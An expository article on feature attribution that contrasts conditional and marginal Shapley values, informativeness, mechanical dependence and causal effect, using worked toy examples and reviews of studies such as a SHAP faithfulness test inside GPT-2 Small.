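# Measuring how much observing a feature tells us about a model's prediction

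## What observing a feature can tell us about a prediction

Feature attribution explains a predictive model's output by giving each variable that describes a case a number, meant to represent that variable's share in the output. A loan applicant may want to know which facts about her explain her high risk score, and a hospital may want to know why a model recommended intensive care for one patient and not another. Researchers have published dozens of methods for producing these numbers, and two methods often give different results for the same prediction. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) trace much of the difference to mathematical choices that users of the methods rarely see.

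Some of the methods measure different things. A postcode can be a good predictor of the score a lender's model gives an applicant even if the model never receives the postcode, because postcodes correlate with income, which the model does receive. The postcode's *informativeness* is how much learning it changes the score we should expect. This depends on both the model and the population. We can't infer from it whether the model would respond to a different postcode, or whether moving house would change anyone's score.

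A *model* is a function $f$ that takes a list of inputs and returns a number, the *prediction*, such as a price, a probability, or a 1 or 0 for yes or no. A *feature* is any measured variable that describes a case, whether or not the model takes it as an input. We write all the features of a case as one list, $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$, and the prediction as $f(x)$. If the model doesn't take a feature as an input, $f$ is constant in that feature. Capital $X$ stands for a case drawn at random from the population, and small $x$ for the particular case being explained.

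The *joint distribution* of the features gives the probability of every combination of their values. It determines the expectation $E[f(X)]$, which is the average prediction over the whole population, and the *conditional expectation* $E[f(X) \mid X_2 = 1]$, which is the average prediction over the cases where feature 2 is 1.

### One small model and three questions

Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be two yes-or-no features, each equal to 1 half the time, that agree in 90% of cases. The model is $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, so it returns the first feature and ignores the second. The case to explain is $(1, 1)$, for which the prediction is 1.

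| $X_1$ | $X_2$ | Probability | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.45 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.05 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.45 | 0 |

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses this model with two features that always agree. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) lets the rate of agreement vary.

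Observing $X_2$ changes the expected prediction even though the model ignores $X_2$. Before we observe anything about a case, the expected prediction is 0.5. Half the population has $X_2 = 1$, and cases with both $X_2 = 1$ and a prediction of 1 make up 0.45 of the population. Observing $X_2 = 1$ therefore raises the expected prediction by 0.4, to $0.45 / 0.5 = 0.9$.

If we run the model again on the same case with the second input, $X_2$, switched from 1 to 0, the prediction stays at 1. Changing $X_2$ doesn't change the prediction in any other case either. *Mechanical dependence* is how much the output changes when one input changes and the other inputs stay fixed or vary independently of it. For $X_2$, it is zero in any population.

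Suppose instead that someone changed the real thing that $X_2$ records, waited for the consequences, measured both features again and then ran the model. The resulting change in the prediction is the *causal effect in the world*. The usual notation for setting a variable, as opposed to observing it, is $do(X_2 = 1)$, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Setting $X_2$ to 1 changes only $X_2$ and the things it affects, whereas the cases in which we observe $X_2 = 1$ also include everything else that tends to accompany a 1.

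The answer here depends on how the features are causally related, which the table does not show. If $X_2$ causes $X_1$ to match it nine times in ten, then setting $X_2$ to 1 for everybody leaves 90% of the population with $X_1 = 1$, and the expected prediction rises to 0.9. If $X_1$ causes $X_2$, setting $X_2$ to 1 doesn't change $X_1$, and the expected prediction stays at 0.5. It also stays at 0.5 if a common cause produces both features, as in the version that Taufiq and colleagues work through. All three causal structures can produce the same table of probabilities, so no amount of this kind of data can distinguish them.

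*Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the contrast with everyday examples. Suppose a model predicts bicycle rentals from the temperature alone and ignores the season. A change of season would still change the prediction, because the season affects the temperature. Now suppose another model predicts hotel occupancy from the season alone and ignores the temperature. Changing the temperature would not change this prediction, because temperature does not affect the season, even though the two features are just as correlated as in the first example.

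*Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) sorts such notions by when a feature counts as irrelevant. Under its functional criterion, $X_2$ is irrelevant to the prediction because $f$ is constant in it. Under its marginal statistical criterion, $X_2$ is relevant because it and the prediction are not independent. Under its conditional statistical criterion, a feature is irrelevant if it adds no information about the prediction once all the other features are known. $X_2$ is irrelevant in this sense too, because $X_1$ determines the prediction. A feature like $X_2$, which is highly informative on its own but adds nothing to the others, is called *redundant*. Any method that gives such a feature a single number has to weight these two situations.

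### The conditional and marginal value functions

With two features one can go through the situations by hand. With more, an attribution needs a rule that gives the expected prediction for every subset $S$ of features that someone might know. Such a rule is a *value function*, $v(S)$. Two forms dominate the literature:

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = E[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S], \qquad v_{\text{marg}}(S) = E[f(x_S, X_{-S})].$$

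$x_S$ is the list of known values, and $X_{-S}$ is the other features. The conditional form averages the predictions of cases that share the known values. The marginal form holds the known values fixed, draws the rest from the population independently of them, and runs the model on the combined values. As Janzing and colleagues point out, this draw preserves the correlations among the remaining features and breaks only their connection with the known ones.

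| Known about the case $(1,1)$ | Conditional | Marginal |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $X_1 = 1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $X_2 = 1$ | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The columns differ only when $X_2$ alone is known. The conditional form uses people who have $X_2 = 1$, most of whom also have $X_1 = 1$. The marginal form combines $X_2 = 1$ with $X_1$ values from everyone, half of which are 0. If the two features were independent, the columns would be the same.

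Many papers call the conditional form observational and the marginal form interventional. Janzing and colleagues justify the second name by distinguishing an object's real features from the inputs given to the algorithm. Overwriting one input leaves the others unchanged, so the expected output afterward is exactly the marginal expectation. Taufiq and colleagues, however, use "interventional" for a broader quantity that can include the effects of changing a real feature on other real features. If $X_2$ causes $X_1$, that quantity is 0.9, while the marginal form gives 0.5. Because the term is used in both ways, readers have to check the formula in each paper.

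### Shapley values

A value function for $d$ features has $2^d$ entries, and most readers want $d$ numbers. The usual way of getting from one to the other is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide what the players of a cooperative game produce together. Features take the place of the players, and $v(S)$ takes the place of what the team $S$ would produce. The share of feature $i$ is

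$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr],$$

where $N$ is the set of all features and $|S|$ the number of features in $S$. The bracket is the change in the expected prediction when feature $i$ becomes known to someone who already knows $S$. The fraction in front is the proportion of the $d!$ possible orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$: there are $|S|!$ ways to arrange the ones before and $(d - |S| - 1)!$ ways to arrange the ones after. The Shapley value is therefore the average change that a feature makes at the moment when it becomes known, over all orders.

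Three features can enter in six orders, which Mase, Owen and Seiler (2023) list in *Variable importance without impossible data*. A given feature enters first in two of them, last in two, and second in two, once behind each of the other features. An exact calculation for all $d$ features needs $d\,2^{d-1}$ separate changes, which is 12 for three features and more than ten million for twenty.

Two features have only two orders. Take the conditional form. If $X_1$ becomes known first, it lifts the expectation from 0.5 to 1 and leaves nothing for $X_2$ to add. If $X_2$ becomes known first, it lifts the expectation from 0.5 to 0.9, and $X_1$ adds the last 0.1. Averaging over the two orders gives

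$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(0.5 + 0.1) = 0.3, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(0 + 0.4) = 0.2.$$

In the marginal form $X_2$ changes nothing in either order, and $X_1$ makes the whole move from 0.5 to 1 in both:

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(0 + 0) = 0.$$

Each pair sums to 0.5, the difference between the prediction of 1 and the average prediction of 0.5. This follows from the efficiency axiom, which requires the shares to add up to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$. The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies efficiency and three other axioms: symmetry, dummy and additivity. Symmetry requires equal shares for two features that make the same change to every subset containing neither of them. The dummy axiom requires a share of zero for a feature that changes no subset's value. Additivity requires that when one value function is the sum of two others, each feature's share is the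 sum of its shares under those two. A feature's attribution for the sum of two models is therefore the sum of its attributions for each model.

All four axioms concern $v$, not how $v$ is derived from the model. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) shows how many different choices of $v$ this allows. Its version of the dummy axiom is about $f$ and requires zero credit for any input the model does not use. The marginal form satisfies this requirement here, but the conditional form does not. The conditional form still satisfies all of Shapley's axioms, because $X_2$ moves $v$ from 0.5 to 0.9 and so is not a dummy in the conditional game. Researchers dispute whether giving credit to an unused input is a defect.

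Symmetry can look just as odd when we consider which features the model uses. If the agreement between the features rises from 90% to 100%, as in the original example of Janzing and colleagues, knowing either feature fixes the prediction. The two are then interchangeable in the conditional game, so each gets 0.25, though the model still uses only one of them. For the case $(1,1)$ and a rate of agreement $p$, the formula that Taufiq and colleagues derive gives $\phi_2 = \tfrac12(p - \tfrac12)$. With the model unchanged, this value is 0 when the features are unrelated, 0.05 at 60% agreement and 0.2 at 90%.

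The value also changes with the case. For somebody with $X_1 = 1$ and $X_2 = 0$, the prediction is still 1, but observing $X_2$ alone would lead us to expect 0.1. The conditional Shapley value of $X_2$ is therefore $-0.2$, and $X_1$ gets 0.7 because observing it raises the expected prediction to 1. The two values again sum to 0.5.

The conditional and marginal forms can agree on one case even when the features are dependent, so such agreement is no evidence that the features are unrelated. Take the additive model $x_1 + x_2$, with the features back at 90% agreement. In the case $(1,1)$, the conditional shares are $0.3 + 0.2$ for each feature and the marginal shares are $0.5 + 0$, so each feature's total is 0.5 under both forms. Sarpong and Commey write that the two forms yield different Shapley values whenever the features are not independent, which is a little too strong. The forms do differ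 in the case $(1,0)$, where the conditional values are $0.9$ and $-0.9$ and the marginal values are $0.5$ and $-0.5$.

### One case or a population, the prediction or the outcome

The attributions so far have been *local*, meaning that each explains the prediction for one case. A *global* attribution summarises a feature's role over a population. Averaging the signed local values does not provide one, because in the conditional form the population average of $v(S)$ is the average prediction whatever $S$ is, so every feature's local Shapley values average to zero. In the example, those of $X_2$ are $0.2$ for half of the population and $-0.2$ for the other half. A common remedy is to average the magnitudes, as Chen, Janizek and colleagues do to rank genes in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*. $X_2$ then gets 0.2 and $X_1$ gets 0.34, since the magnitude for $X_1$ is 0.3 in the nine cases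 out of ten where the features agree and 0.7 in the rest. Another option is to start from a value function that already describes a population, such as the variance in the predictions that the known features account for, or the information they carry in bits.

The prediction is also a different target from the true outcome $Y$ that the model tries to predict. Suppose $Y$ is the toss of a fair coin, unrelated to both features. The model is then useless, and observing $X_2$ tells us nothing about the outcome, since $E[Y \mid X_2 = 1] = 0.5$, but it still tells us as much about the prediction as before. Many importance measures concern the outcome. One is what Raskutti and colleagues call risk-based relevance, the rise in the lowest achievable prediction error when the modeller cannot use a feature. In the coin example, this measure is zero even for $X_1$, although the prediction depends entirely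 on $X_1$. Mase and colleagues also note that we can learn about the model by computation, whereas learning about $E[Y \mid x]$ ordinarily requires gathering data from the world.

### What one needs access to

Analysts have different levels of access to the models they study. With *recorded predictions*, the analyst has a table of cases with their features and the model's outputs, but cannot run the model on new inputs. Mase and colleagues were in this position with COMPAS, a proprietary algorithm for predicting whether criminal defendants will reoffend. With *query access*, the analyst can run the model on inputs of their choice but cannot see its internals. *Access to internals* adds the code and the fitted parameters, so the analyst can compute exact gradients or use an algorithm written for a particular kind of model, such as a decision tree.

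An analyst can estimate the conditional value function from recorded predictions alone. Among 1,000 recorded cases, about 500 will have $X_2 = 1$, and the output will be 1 in about 450 of those, a ratio of 0.9. The analyst does not need to know that $f = x_1$, or even which features the model takes as inputs.

The marginal form requires predictions on mixed cases, which the records may not contain. In the example all four combinations occur, so an analyst who knew that the model had no other inputs could still calculate the marginal values from the records. At 100% agreement the combinations $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ disappear, and the models $x_1$, $x_2$ and $\tfrac12 x_1 + \tfrac12 x_2$ produce identical records. Raskutti and colleagues use the averaging model to make the related point that, when features are duplicated, one cannot tell from the data which of them a prediction rule uses. The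 conditional Shapley values for the case $(1,1)$ are 0.25 for each feature under all three models. The marginal values are 0.5 and 0 for the model $x_1$, 0 and 0.5 for the model $x_2$, and 0.25 each for the average. An analyst who can query the model can identify it with a single run on the input $(1,0)$, which returns 1 for $x_1$, 0 for $x_2$ and 0.5 for the average.

Someone who has the complete code of $f$ but no data on the population cannot compute the informativeness of $X_2$, because the 90% figure is not in the code. The code also does not show whether $X_2$ causes $X_1$ or $X_1$ causes $X_2$. Setting the real $X_2$ to 1 would raise the expected prediction to 0.9 in the first case and leave it at 0.5 in the second.

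## Choosing between informativeness and the model's own use of an input

Anyone who computes Shapley values for a model has to choose a value function, and researchers have disagreed about whether one choice is right in general. The dispute grew out of SHAP, a widely used method and software package for explaining predictions with Shapley values. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced SHAP in 2017 and defined its value function as the conditional expectation. Because this is hard to compute, they approximated it by the marginal expectation, which equals the conditional expectation if the features are independent. Aas, Jullum and Løland then worked on better approximations to the conditional expectation. Janzing and colleagues wrote their paper to discourage such improvements, because they thought the marginal expectation had been the right quantity all along.

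### The argument for the marginal form

Their argument begins with an ordinary problem in causal inference. Suppose that three variables $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$ all influence an outcome $Y$, and that a hidden common cause makes the three correlate. Among cases where we observe $X_1 = x_1$, the other two variables also tend to take particular values, so $E[Y \mid X_1 = x_1]$ mixes the influence of $X_1$ with theirs. If we set $X_1$ by hand instead, $X_2$ and $X_3$ keep their usual distribution:

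$$E[Y \mid do(X_1 = x_1)] = \int E[Y \mid x_1, x_2, x_3]\, p(x_2, x_3)\, dx_2\, dx_3.$$

The average uses $p(x_2, x_3)$, where the conditional expectation would use $p(x_2, x_3 \mid x_1)$.

Janzing and colleagues apply this to a model by taking $Y$ as its output and the three variables as its inputs, which we can set one at a time. The only causal assumption is that the inputs determine the output. This is true of every model, so the analyst doesn't need a theory of how the real features affect each other. If relevance means the effect of setting an input, the marginal form measures it, and giving any credit to an input the function ignores is a mistake.

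They supported the argument with experiments on linear models, $f(x) = \alpha_0 + \sum_j \alpha_j x_j$, and took $\alpha_j(x_j - E[X_j])$ as the true contribution of feature $j$. In 1,000 simulated runs, they drew three or ten correlated Gaussian features, set some coefficients to zero, and computed both kinds of Shapley value. In another 1,000 runs, they used smartphone recordings of human activity, each time picking four of 561 features at random and fitting a linear model to predict one from the other three. The marginal values came closer to the assumed truth, but $\alpha_j(x_j - E[X_j])$ is exactly the marginal Shapley value of a linear model, as a formula in Chen and colleagues confirms. The experiments therefore show how far conditional values can lie from marginal ones when features correlate, but they can't establish which is the better target.

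Sundararajan and Najmi object to the conditional form on similar grounds, without the causal language. In one of their examples, the model returns $y^2$ and never uses $x$. Nearly all cases have $x = 1$ and $y$ equal to 1 or 2, but one very rare case has $x = 5$ and $y = 5$. The average prediction is about 2.5, and the prediction for the rare case is 25. Since no other case has $x = 5$, learning that $x = 5$ raises the expected prediction to 25, just as learning that $y = 5$ does. The conditional Shapley values divide the difference of 22.5 equally between the two features, so the unused $x$ gets 11.25. Sundararajan and Najmi worry that if a rule forbids the use of a feature and the developer complies, a large attribution could still convince an auditor that the model is sensitive to it.

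They found the same effect in medical data on 442 patients. They trained a linear model to predict the progression of diabetes from ten measurements, using the lasso, a fitting procedure that sets many coefficients exactly to zero. The lasso kept only body mass index (BMI), blood pressure and one blood serum measurement, yet the conditional values of the other seven features weren't zero. This may be partly due to how they estimated the values, which was to average predictions over recorded patients who matched exactly on the known features. If only one patient has a particular value of a feature, that value identifies the patient and therefore the prediction, even if the feature is unrelated to anything the model uses.

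The sign of a conditional attribution can also mislead. Take their model $100x + y$, which rises with $y$, in a population split equally among the cases $(1,1)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. The conditional Shapley value of $y$ is about 16 in the case $(1,0)$ and about $-8$ in the case $(1,1)$. Raising $y$ from 0 to 1 raises the prediction but lowers the attribution, because everybody with $y = 0$ has $x = 1$, and $x$ has a far larger effect on the prediction. The negative value correctly reflects that learning $y = 1$ before $x$ lowers the expected prediction from 67 to 51, but it gives the wrong sign for the model's response to $y$.

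### Inputs that never occur

Marginal attributions require mixed cases that may not match any real person, such as a 19-year-old loan applicant with 25 years of work experience. Chen and colleagues credit this objection to Frye and colleagues, who pointed out that the marginal form evaluates the model on "impossible data points". Sundararajan and Najmi prefer to replace the missing inputs with those of a single reference input, called a *baseline*, but they acknowledge that this can be unrealistic too. If the baseline is a black image, for example, the model has to classify pictures that mix black pixels with the original ones. The problem also arises with combinations that are possible but rare. In the earlier two-feature example with 90% agreement, half of the marginal draws that fix $X_2 = 1$ set $X_1 = 0$, although only one case in twenty has this combination.

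Training does little to constrain a model's output on such inputs. Suppose that two yes-or-no features always agree, and compare the models

$$A(x_1, x_2) = x_1, \qquad B(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + 10\,(x_1 - x_2).$$

In every case that can occur, $x_1 - x_2$ is zero, so the two models give identical predictions. For the case $(1,1)$, the marginal Shapley values are 0.5 and 0 under $A$, but 5.5 and $-5$ under $B$. The values under $B$ are large because they depend on outputs for cases that cannot occur, such as $B(1,0) = 11$ and $B(0,1) = -10$. For cases that can occur, $B$ returns only 0 or 1.

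A defender of the marginal form can reply that $B$ does contain the extra term, and that anyone who might feed it mismatched values needs to know. This is a good reply if such values could occur in practice. But a user who applies $B$ only to real cases gets an explanation dominated by inputs that never occur. Behaviour on those inputs can mislead an audit because it changes the attributions without changing any real prediction. Sarpong and Commey list this among the common failure modes of attribution methods.

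No method can avoid both problems if its attributions must add up to the difference between the prediction and the average. A third model, $C(x_1, x_2) = x_2$, also agrees with $A$ in every case that can occur, so a method that depends only on the predictions for those cases must give $A$ and $C$ the same attributions. If it also gives zero to every unused input, then $x_2$ gets zero because $A$ ignores it, and $x_1$ gets zero because $C$ ignores it. But the two attributions must add up to 0.5. A method that shares out the whole difference must therefore either credit some unused inputs, as the conditional form does, or depend on cases that cannot occur, as the marginal form does.

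### Credit for features that the model does not take

Analysts sometimes want an explanation to credit a feature that the model doesn't use. Chen and colleagues fitted a linear model of five-year mortality to data on 25,535 people from a US health survey, using age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference as inputs and deliberately leaving out BMI. BMI's marginal Shapley values were zero, but its conditional values were nonzero because BMI correlates with the inputs. Including it in the explanation also lowered the credit given to the other features. The same calculation could reveal that a model depends indirectly on a sensitive feature that its developers excluded, although Chen and colleagues note that a simple correlation analysis might also find this.

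Developers who remove a protected attribute such as ethnicity from a model's inputs often hope that this makes the model fair. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, explains that this approach, known as "fairness through unawareness", fails because other features can serve as proxies for the attribute. The marginal form gives zero to any attribute that isn't an input, however much the model relies on its proxies, so an auditor can't infer from a marginal value of zero that the scores are unrelated to ethnicity.

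Chen and colleagues conclude that the right choice depends on the application, and on whether attributions should be "true to the model" or "true to the data". They illustrate each case with an experiment.

The first uses records from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site, to train a logistic regression that predicts which borrowers will default. It ranks each applicant's features by Shapley value, then sets the features to their average values one after another, up to ten of them, and records how far the predicted log odds of default fall. (The log odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of default to the probability of repayment.) Following the marginal ranking lowered the predicted risk much more than following the conditional ranking, which sometimes put features the model barely used near the top.

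The experiment's design made this result predictable. Logistic regression is linear in the log odds, so setting feature $i$ to its mean lowers them by $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, where $\beta_i$ is the coefficient and $\mu_i$ the mean. This difference is also the feature's marginal Shapley value when the attributions explain the log odds, so replacing features in descending order of that value lowers the log odds at least as fast as any other order. The experiment illustrates well how marginal values predict the model's response when somebody overwrites its inputs.

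For the biology example, they used measurements of the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. They simulated each patient's response to a drug as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise, so they knew which genes mattered. After fitting a lasso model, they ranked the genes by the average magnitude of their Shapley values and counted how many of the 40 appeared by each position. Ranking by conditional Shapley values found more of the 40 genes at every position.

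This is because the lasso tends to keep one gene from each correlated group and drop the others. If it drops a gene that affects the drug response, that gene's marginal value is zero, but its conditional value still gives it credit for its correlation with the gene the model kept. A biologist looking for genes to test in the laboratory doesn't care which of them a particular model kept. But conditional values also give credit to genes that merely correlate with a cause, so a high rank is a reason to test a gene and doesn't establish that it affects the response.

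Chen and colleagues also tried replacing the lasso with an elastic net, a fitting procedure that spreads weight over correlated features. Marginal values for the elastic net recovered more of the true genes than marginal values for the lasso did, and worked about as well as conditional values for the lasso. The elastic net took seconds to fit, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop. Changing the model only makes sense when the model is a tool for studying the data, and not when, for example, a rejected applicant needs an explanation of the model that the bank actually uses.

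### Direct and associative importance

The same distinction applies to global methods. *Decomposition of Global Feature Importance into Direct and Associative Components (DEDACT)* (König, Freiesleben and colleagues, 2021) separates *direct importance*, which concerns the inputs a model uses, from *associative importance*, which concerns the information a variable carries. In the paper's example, a model predicts from postcode and job experience. Ethnicity correlates with postcode but isn't an input, so it has associative importance but no direct importance.

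Both measures compare prediction errors. Let $L$ be the error for one case, such as the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome $Y$. Let $\tilde X$ be the features of an unrelated case drawn from the population, and let $\tilde X^{(j)}$ be the features of a case drawn from those that share the value of feature $j$ with the case in question. In the simplest version,

$$\text{direct}_j = E[L(Y, f(\tilde X))] - E[L(Y, f(X_j, \tilde X_{-j}))],$$

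$$\text{associative}_j = E[L(Y, f(\tilde X))] - E[L(Y, f(\tilde X^{(j)}))].$$

Direct and associative importance both start with a model that receives only noise. To measure direct importance, we restore the true value of input $j$ and leave the rest as noise. To measure associative importance, we redraw every input given the value of feature $j$, which partly restores any input that correlates with it. Direct importance therefore corresponds to the marginal value function, and associative importance to the conditional one.

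These measures concern errors, so they depend on the outcome as well as the model. An analyst who only cares about the prediction can use it in place of $Y$.

König and colleagues then connect the two measures with two further quantities. "AI via" is the part of a variable's associative importance that enters the model through a chosen input. "DI from" is the part of an input's direct importance that comes from information about a chosen variable. They demonstrate both on a simulated diagnosis of prostate cancer. The training labels wrongly reflect patients' levels of PSA, a protein that doctors used for decades as a sign of the disease. The developers try to avoid this bias by giving the model only another biomarker and how much the patient cycles. But cycling raises PSA, so the model learns to use cycling as a proxy for it. The decomposition shows that the influence of PSA enters through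 cycling and that PSA accounts for all of cycling's direct importance, which suggests that the developers should remove cycling from the model.

An overall associative score would have shown that there was a leak, but not which input was responsible. König and colleagues tested the method only on simulated data, with linear relationships that make the conditional distributions easy to estimate. The calculations also require running the model on inputs drawn separately from one another, which can reintroduce unrealistic combinations.

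Several common methods fit into this scheme:

| Method | What the analyst changes | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | One input, by a very small amount | Mechanical dependence close to one case |
| Integrated gradients | All inputs, in small steps from a baseline to the case | Mechanical dependence along that path |
| Permutation importance | One input, by shuffling it among cases | Mechanical dependence, as a loss of accuracy |
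| Ablation | One input or internal activation, by setting it to a fixed value | Mechanical dependence relative to that value |
| Marginal Shapley value | Sets of inputs, by random draws | Mechanical dependence averaged over those draws |
| Conditional Shapley value | Which features are known | Informativeness |

A gradient is the slope of the output with respect to one input while the others stay fixed. It is zero for every unused input, but it can also be zero for an important one if the output is flat near the case being explained. Integrated gradients add up the slopes along a straight line from a baseline to that case. Permutation importance shuffles one column of the data, reruns the model and records how much the error rises. Ablation needs a value that stands for "off", often zero. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) points out that the meaning of zero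 can be arbitrary and that an all-zeros baseline can produce counterintuitive attributions.

Methods that measure mechanical dependence can disagree with each other. Sundararajan and Najmi compare two of them on the function $(x_1 + x_2)^3$, with a baseline of $(0,0)$ and an input of $(5,1)$, which gives an output of 216. Integrated gradients assign 180 to $x_1$ and 36 to $x_2$, in proportion to their values. Shapley values with the same baseline assign 170 and 46, because they change each input from its baseline value to its actual value in a single step. Neither result measures how strongly the two features correlate in a population.

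### A test inside a language model

If an attribution measures mechanical dependence, it should predict what happens when someone intervenes on the input. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tried to test this inside GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rewrites a language model's activations as many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Theirs rewrote the activations of layer 7 using 32,768 features.

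They then trained two small classifiers, called *probes*, to tell from these features whether a sentence from a film review was positive or negative. One probe was linear and classified 76% of sentences correctly. The other was a neural network that used 116 of the features and classified 74% correctly. They used SHAP and two gradient-based methods to attribute each probe's output to the features. Xie and Al-Moubayed then intervened on GPT-2 itself by switching off individual features or increasing their activation, and measured the change in GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word.

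In the main test, they increased each of the 116 features at the last token (a word or part of a word) of a sentence. The rank correlation between the size of a feature's average SHAP value and the size of its effect was 0.26 for the linear probe and 0.28 for the neural network. Both correlations remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The signed SHAP values didn't predict the direction of the effect; their correlations of $-0.05$ and $-0.16$ were not statistically significant. The linear probe's raw weights did predict the direction, with a correlation of 0.41. In ten smaller tests, each on 20 random features, no correlation was significant after the correction.

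A further experiment tested how well SHAP distinguishes the features whose activation changes when a sentence is edited from other features. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, SHAP scored 0.79 when the edit added a phrase with a sentiment word to a neutral sentence, and 0.52 when the edit deleted the only sentiment word from a sentence.

The value function in this study was marginal, since the software filled in missing features from 100 background sentences without regard to the known ones. Xie and Al-Moubayed call this "interventional" SHAP, as Janzing and colleagues would. The study therefore didn't test conditional attributions, and its results shouldn't be taken as evidence that SHAP gives credit to merely correlated features. Even if it had tested conditional attributions, a mismatch with the interventions would not have been an error, because switching off a feature doesn't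 measure how informative the feature is.

The study also used SHAP to explain the probes but intervened on GPT-2, which is a different function. A probe learns to predict human labels and can rely on a feature that GPT-2's later layers never use, so the attributions could describe the probe perfectly and still fail to predict the effect on GPT-2. The study tests whether one can infer GPT-2's behaviour from attributions for a probe, and the results show that one can do so only weakly.

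The way they averaged the SHAP values creates another problem. For the linear probe, a feature's SHAP value is $w_j(x_j - \mu_j)$, where $w_j$ is the probe's weight and $\mu_j$ is the feature's mean over the 100 background sentences. They averaged these signed values over 2,000 other sentences. Both samples come from a random split of the same data, so $x_j - \mu_j$ should average to about zero, and the sign of what remains depends largely on which 100 sentences were in the background. This alone could explain why the averages failed to predict direction when the raw weights succeeded. Values for single sentences don't have this problem. Among the features active in a sentence, they predicted direction better than the averages did, with a mean correlation of 0.14 against $-0.31$ for the linear probe.

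SHAP and the gradient methods agreed much better with one another (correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 for the neural network probe) than with the interventions. This is unsurprising, since they all measured how the same probe responds to its inputs, and for a linear probe the three are algebraically identical. Xie and Al-Moubayed rightly warn against treating such agreement as evidence about causes. Disagreement is just as hard to interpret, because some methods may have failed or they may have measured different things. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

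### Deciding which question to ask

Based on the example of models $A$ and $C$, an analyst can ask whether the answer to their question should change if the model were replaced with another that gives the same prediction in every case that can occur but uses different inputs. If the answer should stay the same, the question is about informativeness, and the conditional form is appropriate. If it should change, the question is about mechanical dependence, and the analyst needs the marginal form, a gradient or a direct intervention on the input. If the answer depends on what would happen if the real feature changed, neither value function is enough.

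**Debugging.** Suppose that a hospital's model gives strange predictions after a software update, and the engineers suspect that the weight column now contains pounds instead of kilograms. A model that used waist circumference instead of weight would not have this fault, so the engineers need to measure mechanical dependence. A conditional attribution could lead them to check columns that the model never reads. The objection to impossible inputs has little force here, because the fault itself produces strange combinations. The engineers can run the model on the same records with the weights in each unit. Informativeness is useful for a different kind of bug, in which the predictions track something they shouldn't, as with PSA in the simulated diagnosis. Once the developers know about the leak, they still need a measure of direct use to find the input responsible.

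**Auditing for proxies.** Suppose an auditor wants to know whether an applicant's ethnicity helps predict the score a lender's model will give. This question concerns informativeness, because replacing the model with one that produces the same scores from other inputs would make no difference to any applicant. High informativeness doesn't establish that the lender discriminates unfairly. As Ferrara notes, scores may correlate with gender only because gender correlates with education, which may be relevant to the decision. Ferrara's thesis includes a method for testing whether a protected attribute still predicts a ranking after accounting for task-relevant features. The method requires the features, the protected attributes and the ranking, but not the scoring function. If the model doesn't take the attribute as an input and the auditor accounts for every input it does take, the attribute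 can't add any predictive information. The auditor therefore has to decide which inputs may legitimately explain a difference between groups, since no attribution method can settle that.

**Advising a rejected applicant.** The applicant wants to know what she could change to get the loan. Another model with the same predictions might raise her score for different changes, so informativeness is the wrong quantity. Marginal values suit her question better, but they may attribute most of the score to her age. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest choosing a baseline that matches her on everything she can't change, so that only the other features receive attribution. The attributions then describe how the score responds when some entries on her form change and the others stay fixed. In practice, changing one entry may change others. For example, if she closes a credit card to reduce her number of open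 accounts, she also reduces her available credit, and the model may use both.

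## Choosing between informativeness and causal effect in the world

To predict how closing a credit card would change the rejected applicant's score, we need to know which real features affect which others. We usually can't learn this from recorded data, so we have to rely on experiments, experts or assumptions.

### A discount that lowers the expected prediction

Suppose a company sells software subscriptions and uses a model to predict the probability that each customer will renew. Half of the customers are heavy users. The sales staff want to keep customers who might leave, so they give a discount to 80% of light users but only 20% of heavy users. The model takes usage $u$ (1 for heavy, 0 for light) and the discount $d$ (1 or 0) as inputs:

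$$f(u, d) = 0.4 + 0.4u + 0.1d.$$

Suppose also that the formula correctly describes the world, so a discount makes any customer 10 percentage points more likely to renew.

The average prediction is 0.65. Only one in five discounted customers is a heavy user, so observing a discount lowers the expected prediction by 0.07, to $0.4 + 0.4 \times 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.58$. But if the company gave everyone a discount, half of the customers would still be heavy users, and the average prediction would rise by 0.05, to $0.4 + 0.4 \times 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.70$.

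The signs differ because usage affects both who gets a discount and who renews, which makes it a *common cause*, or *confounder*. If the company has recorded usage, an analyst can compare customers with the same usage and then average the results over the whole population. This gives 0.70 with a discount and 0.60 without one, and the difference of 0.10 is the correct effect. This calculation, called *adjustment*, relies on the assumption that no unmeasured common cause remains.

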